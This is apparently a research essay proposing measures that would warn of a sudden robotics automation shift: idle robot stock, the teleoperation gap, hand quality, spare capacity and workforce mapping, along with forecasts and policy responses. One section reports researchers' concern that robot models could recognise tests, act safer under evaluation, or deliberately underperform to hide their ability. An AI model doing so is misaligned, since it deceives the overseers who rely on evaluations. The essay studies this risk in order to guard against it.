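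Shipments of humanoids come somewhat earlier, because companies sell the robots before they are very useful. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee calls humanoids a canary in the coal mine. If robotics advanced quickly while factories made few humanoids, he would conclude that specialized machines still needed people beside them. If the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even with mediocre bodies, he would conclude that he was wrong.

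### Two countries with the same count

Suppose one million autonomous robots would end the physical-labor bottleneck in a country. Two countries each report 20,000. The first has no other robots that could do the work, so it must build 980,000 more. If its fleet doubles once a year, it needs

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 5.6 doublings

or about 5.6 years. The second country has a million controllable robots, but at present only 20,000 of them run a program good enough to work unattended. The second country is one software release and its rollout away from the end of the bottleneck, which might mean a few weeks. The usual statistic is 20,000 in both places.

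Most real cases would fall between the two. If N is the number of robots that would end the bottleneck, C the number that could run the new software on the day it arrives, and d the doubling time in years, then

years left after the release = d × log₂(N ÷ C)

With N at one million and d at one year, the result depends on C as follows.

| Robots that could run the new software | Years left after the release |
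|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 |
| 250,000 | 2.0 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | None, apart from the rollout |

Each doubling of the idle stock shortens the warning time by exactly one year. Halving N, the number of people AI systems need, has the same effect. Warning time depends on the ratio of idle robots to N, so estimating it requires tracking both.

The first country can also lose most of its warning time. If its officials ignore the fleet until it reaches 250,000, they have two years left of the original 5.6. If their figures are also nine months old, they have 15 months.

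No country today resembles the second one. By the earlier estimate, today's robots could replace only a few percent of the tens of millions of people AI systems probably need. The example shows what a statistic must include for observers to notice if that changes.

### The case against counting hardware

Industrial arms have been numerous for decades without any sudden change. Denain and Rivière report that manufacturers were already making close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s. After a long plateau, China's industrial expansion started another period of growth in the 2010s, and annual output now doubles about every eight years. Treating a large stock of arms as a warning would have given a false alarm for thirty years, and treating rapid growth in the stock as a warning would have given one in the 2010s, when the growth came from Chinese factories buying ordinary programmed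 machines.

Totals also include many machines that are of little use for most physical labor, since most of the robots made each year are vacuum cleaners and drones. Even IFR's careful series measure different things. Its industrial robots only have to be reprogrammable, so that series counts hardware regardless of the software it runs. Our World in Data's *Annual professional service robots installed globally, by application area* (2025) describes IFR's professional service robots as semi-autonomous or fully autonomous machines that already perform useful tasks. Adding the two series would combine an early signal, hardware that may still need better software, with a late one, robots that are already useful.

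The argument that hardware gives plenty of warning by itself applies only to robots that nobody has built yet. Factories would need years to make humanoids by the million, as Forethought notes, and large factories are hard to hide. Lee accepts that once production of a good robot has started, its growth and falling cost become quite predictable. But for an arm that a factory bought in 2019, the warning came in 2019, and if nobody recorded then whether it had a camera and an open interface, the only way to find out is to check now. The visibility of hardware is a reason to count it, because only people who count it get the warning.

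Brooks would expect more warning even after the software works. He argues that getting a machine to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume supply chains, deployments and customer support will just happen. His argument is persuasive for a new product but weaker for a fleet whose owner already has the repair crews, spare parts and network, as Amazon did when it installed DeepFleet. He is probably right about arms that need a retrofit first.

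Rivière and Denain report a further doubt, that better software may have little left to do in factories. On this view, manufacturers have already split the work into narrow jobs for machines and thinking jobs for people, and few tasks are held up only by a lack of dexterity. Smarter arms would then be nice to have but would not change much. Rivière and Denain also give the reply that general robots could reach small companies that cannot afford a custom production line, and that nobody can easily predict what very different machines would make possible.

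These objections show that a count of robots is a poor alarm on its own. The count indicates how large a sudden change could be, but not when it would happen. The timing depends on software, so an alarm should require both a large idle stock of robots and fast-improving robot policies. Thirty years of factory arms would not have set it off, because the arms kept repeating their programs. If the hardware and software signals each gave a false alarm in one year out of five, independently, both would be wrong together in only one year out of 25. They would not be fully independent, since excitement about robots drives both sales and research, but the combination would still be much better than either signal alone.

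### How a capability could stay out of sight

The software half of this alarm has a weakness, which is that outsiders see only what developers show them.

**Unreleased models.** A laboratory can keep a working policy to itself indefinitely. In October 2025 the forecasting website Metaculus listed a Forbes headline reporting that two startups, Rhoda AI and Genesis AI, were building humanoid robots "in stealth". Genesis AI published a video of a robot cooking a 20-step meal the following year. Large companies also run trials before announcing them. When Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, it already had a success rate from two Mercedes-Benz production lines, so the robots must have been working there while the public still thought the previous version was the state of the art.

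Delays of a few months matter little if a robot fleet takes years to grow, but in the second country of the example, they could be longer than the whole warning time.

Rivière and Denain explain that most robot videos show a robot its developers tuned for one task in one setting, so viewers cannot tell whether it could manage a different lock, kitchen or shoe. One company's video of a robot putting earphones into their case changes speed, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. Other videos play at up to ten times real speed. In a video of 1X's humanoid, Neo, watering plants, a person appears to be controlling the robot.

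Physical Intelligence filmed its robots doing difficult household tasks, including turning a key in a lock, and they succeeded about 52 percent of the time on average. A policy that succeeded 99 percent of the time would have produced the same videos. So the first video of a breakthrough may look much like earlier ones, and viewers who have learned to discount those will discount it too. Long, uncut demonstrations are rare but more useful, because they let outsiders judge a robot's speed and how it recovers from mistakes. Figure, for example, showed a humanoid sorting packages for an hour without a break, about four times slower than a worker and with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent.

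Developers can also underrate their own systems. Physical Intelligence's air-fryer robot improved sharply once its team explained the task to it better, so anyone who had tested it an hour earlier would have reported a failure.

**An AI that conceals its ability.** Alt and colleagues expect robot models to learn to tell tests from real work, as some language models already can. Developers test robots heavily in simulation, and a simulated kitchen looks different from a real one. Alt and colleagues worry most that a model that recognizes a test could behave more safely in it than in real use. It could also perform below its ability, so that its developers underestimate it.

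This is a prediction about robots. To hide its abilities, a model would have to recognize a test, have some reason to fail on purpose, and fail believably across thousands of attempts. Testing real robots in real workplaces would make the deception harder, but Alt and colleagues note that such tests are slow and expensive, and that researchers cannot ethically stage many of the dangerous situations.

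Measurements of robot bodies are much less exposed to these problems. A model that performed badly on purpose would lower its own score without changing what a person can do by operating the same arm. The gap between the two would then look wider than it was, so anyone worried about wide gaps would worry more. Teleoperated videos are useful for the same reason. The Neo video is worthless as evidence of autonomy, but it shows that the body can water a plant when a person controls it.

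### Five things to measure

An early-warning system could be built from five measures. Organizations already collect parts of each one.

| Measure | Who could collect it | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable robots, by kind | IFR, national statistics agencies | Yearly counts of robots, without their sensors, networks or interfaces |
| Gap between teleoperated and autonomous performance | Independent test laboratories, Epoch AI | Epoch AI's ratings of autonomous performance on 14 tasks |
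| Quality and output of robot hands | Hand makers, standards bodies | Scattered research results |
| Spare production capacity | Epoch AI, industry ministries | Epoch AI's estimates for components |
| People needed to run the AI supply chain | Labor statistics agencies, with chip and power companies | Employment tables by occupation |

IFR already asks manufacturers what they sell. To count controllable robots, it could also ask whether each model ships with cameras and force sensors, whether its controller accepts outside commands, and whether the maker can update it remotely. For humanoids, asking the five largest makers would cover most of the market, since they accounted for 85 percent of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家.

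Older arms are harder, since only their owners know what people have added to them, but a sample would be enough. The share of arms that new software could use was the most uncertain number in the estimate of worker-equivalents, with a plausible range from 1 to 25 percent. If the true share is about 5 percent, a random sample of n arms gives a 95 percent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ n)

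which is one percentage point when n is about 1,800. Arms in the same factory resemble each other, so a real survey would need several times as many. It would still be a small job for a statistics agency. With the other assumptions unchanged, it would narrow the total from between 112,500 and 1.6 million worker-equivalents to between 300,000 and 425,000.

**The teleoperation gap.** Rivière and Denain recorded the reliability, speed, cost and adaptability of autonomous robots on each task. Testers could measure the teleoperation gap by also having a skilled operator do each task through the same robot and comparing the results. The operator would need the best control equipment available, because one robot hand seemed unable to turn a screwdriver with ordinary equipment when it could in fact do so. Testers would also need many attempts. At a success rate near 50 percent, the margin of error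 is about 15 points either way with 40 attempts, and about 5 points with roughly 400.

Repeating the test every quarter would show how much ability was unused and how fast software was catching up. Suppose operators succeed 90 percent of the time, and the robot's own program improves from 20 to 45 to 70 percent over a year. At that pace it would match the operators in about five months, although the last failures usually take longer to remove. Convergent Robotics, the laboratory that Alt and colleagues are starting, plans to test leading models on real robots from the beginning and would be a natural place to run the test.

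Cotra told Lee that she wants one line on a graph showing how robot hands are improving and another showing how fast factories make humanoids. She also wants to know why good hands don't exist yet. If somebody could build a great hand for $100 million, and the only reason companies haven't is that it would be unprofitable, hands could improve quickly once there was software to use them. If nobody knows how to build one, the wait would be longer and harder to shorten with money.

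No organization appears to publish the number of robot hands made each year or a regular score for their quality. Such a score could reasonably start with fingertip force, touch resolution, price and hours of use before failure. The supply of small gear reducers is a partial substitute for these measures. Denain and Rivière point out that fingers need much smaller reducers than other joints, and that existing suppliers may lack the capacity to make them. New factories for these parts would therefore be an early sign that someone expected to sell dexterous robots in large numbers.

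**Spare production capacity.** A robot factory running below capacity can raise output sooner than anyone could build a new factory. Agility's factory for its humanoid, Digit, has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes between 150 and 500 a year, at most 5 percent of the target. They also calculated how many humanoids the world's current supply of each component could support if all of it went to humanoids.

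| Component | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, used in wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Manufacturers shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, and could increase that rate almost eightfold before using up the supply of the scarcest component. Other industries need these components too, so the real room for growth is smaller. Observers should look for capacity that grows much faster than orders.

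Company reports are the quickest source. IT之家 reports that UBTech, the third-largest humanoid maker in that quarter, raised its 2026 target for the Walker S to 5,000 robots. UBTech sells the robot mainly to car and electronics factories. Global Times gives revenue through September 2026 for Unitree and the robot maker Siasun, from reports that came out within weeks. Company figures arrive most of a year sooner than IFR's, but they are less consistent, and companies have reasons to exaggerate.

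Cotra wants a map of AI production that records what people and machines do at each step. She suggests starting with how automated the power industry and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC are today. Her test question is how many people could drop dead without affecting the AI systems.

*The AI industrial explosion part 5* used data on employment by occupation to find which jobs an economy devoted to building robots would have to automate. They are mainly heavy-industry trades. Waiters, doctors, teachers and lawyers hardly appear, so the list can leave out much of the workforce. Deciding exactly where the list should end is harder. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, doubted that anyone could separate chips and energy from the rest of the economy, since each depends on thousands of other products. As long as mines employ people, a strict count would have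 to include the farmers who feed them.

This is also the only one of the five measures that might show the bottleneck ending without robots. Cotra thinks very capable AI systems might skip robots by directing laboratory work to develop small, self-copying machines based on biology. A perfect census of arms and humanoids would give no warning of that, and even the count of people might not fall until the machines were at work.

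### What forecasters expect

Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of robotics questions alongside Denain and Rivière's study. Metaculus combines its users' predictions into one forecast. By October 2026, the profile page of exmateriae, a Metaculus user who posts many of its questions, showed these forecasts, among others.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will robots on sale be able to build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
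| When will robots on sale be able to build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |

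The personal computer task is the most useful of these for the overhang argument because the robot must plug in cables in a cramped space, and most policies still fail at this kind of contact work. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted the whole job. They put furniture assembly at an even earlier stage, with only parts of it demonstrated, yet the forecasters expect it three months sooner than the computer task. The two groups may be applying different standards.

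Some forecasts are moving quickly. In June 2026, the forecast date for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. Four months later it was February 2030, so the expected wait shrank from 50 months to 40. The number of forecasters rose from 19 to 23 in that time, so a few newcomers could account for part of the change.

Another question, with more forecasters, is whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for less than $20,000 before 2030. In July 2026, 112 Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 74 percent, up from 42 to 45 percent the previous October. Simple humanoids already sold for less than $20,000, so the increase mostly reflects greater confidence that robots will learn from video.

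Older forecasts give a rough idea of the long run. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected a reliable general household robot in August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038. On another question, they expected buyers to acquire about 3.5 million humanoids for household tasks before 2030. If manufacturers ship around 54,000 humanoids in 2026, annual output would have to grow about 3.6-fold each year through 2029 to reach that total, even if every robot went to a household. The forecast of 3.5 million seems too high, given that entertainment and research still take most of the supply.

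Bank of America forecasts slower growth, from 90,000 humanoids in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030, according to Reuters. That implies a doubling roughly every 13 months, close to the pace in the example of the two countries. But shipments are already behind the 2026 forecast. Makers shipped 38,000 in the first nine months and would have to ship 52,000 in the last three to meet it, more than three times as many as in the third quarter.

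These forecasts are incomplete as a warning system because they don't cover how many robots already in place could do a task once the software exists. The questions on exmateriae's page cover when robots on sale will perform a task, how many companies will succeed, or how many machines will reach a battlefield. A question about the teleoperation gap, or about the share of arms that accept outside commands, would provide the missing information, but someone would first have to collect the data to resolve it.

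### What months of warning would allow

Perlo and colleagues expect advances in robotics to shorten the time available to act, and suspect policymakers will notice only after a headline-grabbing breakthrough. They recommend mandatory testing and certification for AI-run robots, clearer rules on who pays for harm, and plans for large economic effects. A government with years of warning could do all of this, negotiate with other countries, and keep trained people in the industries that AI systems depend on. With only months, it would mostly have to rely on powers and agreements it already had. Perlo and colleagues see industry standards as a possible stopgap, because legislation and treaties take longer.

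The most useful step in that case would be to slow the rollout. If the main humanoid makers agreed to send any major new policy first to 1 percent of their robots, then to 10 percent and then to the rest, with a month between stages, they would add two months of warning. Outside testers could use the first month to measure what the policy could do on real machines. The agreement would not cover factory arms, whose owners control their updates, so a government would need a list of the largest fleets and the people responsible for them.

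It could also order power stations, chip plants and repair companies to keep their present crews for a fixed period, whatever the new robots could do. This would cost those companies money, but it would preserve the dependence on human labor while officials found out how widely the software could be used.

Switching robots off might be the slowest part, if technicians have to visit every site. Suppose a country's 60,000 robots stand at 20,000 sites and a technician can deal with four sites a day. Five hundred technicians would finish in ten working days. If the country had a million robots at 300,000 sites, the same technicians would need 150 working days, about seven months. To finish in ten days, the country would need 7,500 technicians, and it would have to train them before the warning came.

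The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europe plans for energy shortages and pandemics without knowing whether they will happen, and should plan for AI's disruption of jobs in the same way. The likelihood of false alarms affects which preparations make sense. A survey of factory arms or a practice shutdown is cheap enough to justify on an early signal that may prove wrong. Halting updates to working robots, or paying thousands of people to stay in jobs that machines could do, would be hard to defend after a second false alarm, so a government might reasonably wait until both the hardware and software signals were strong.
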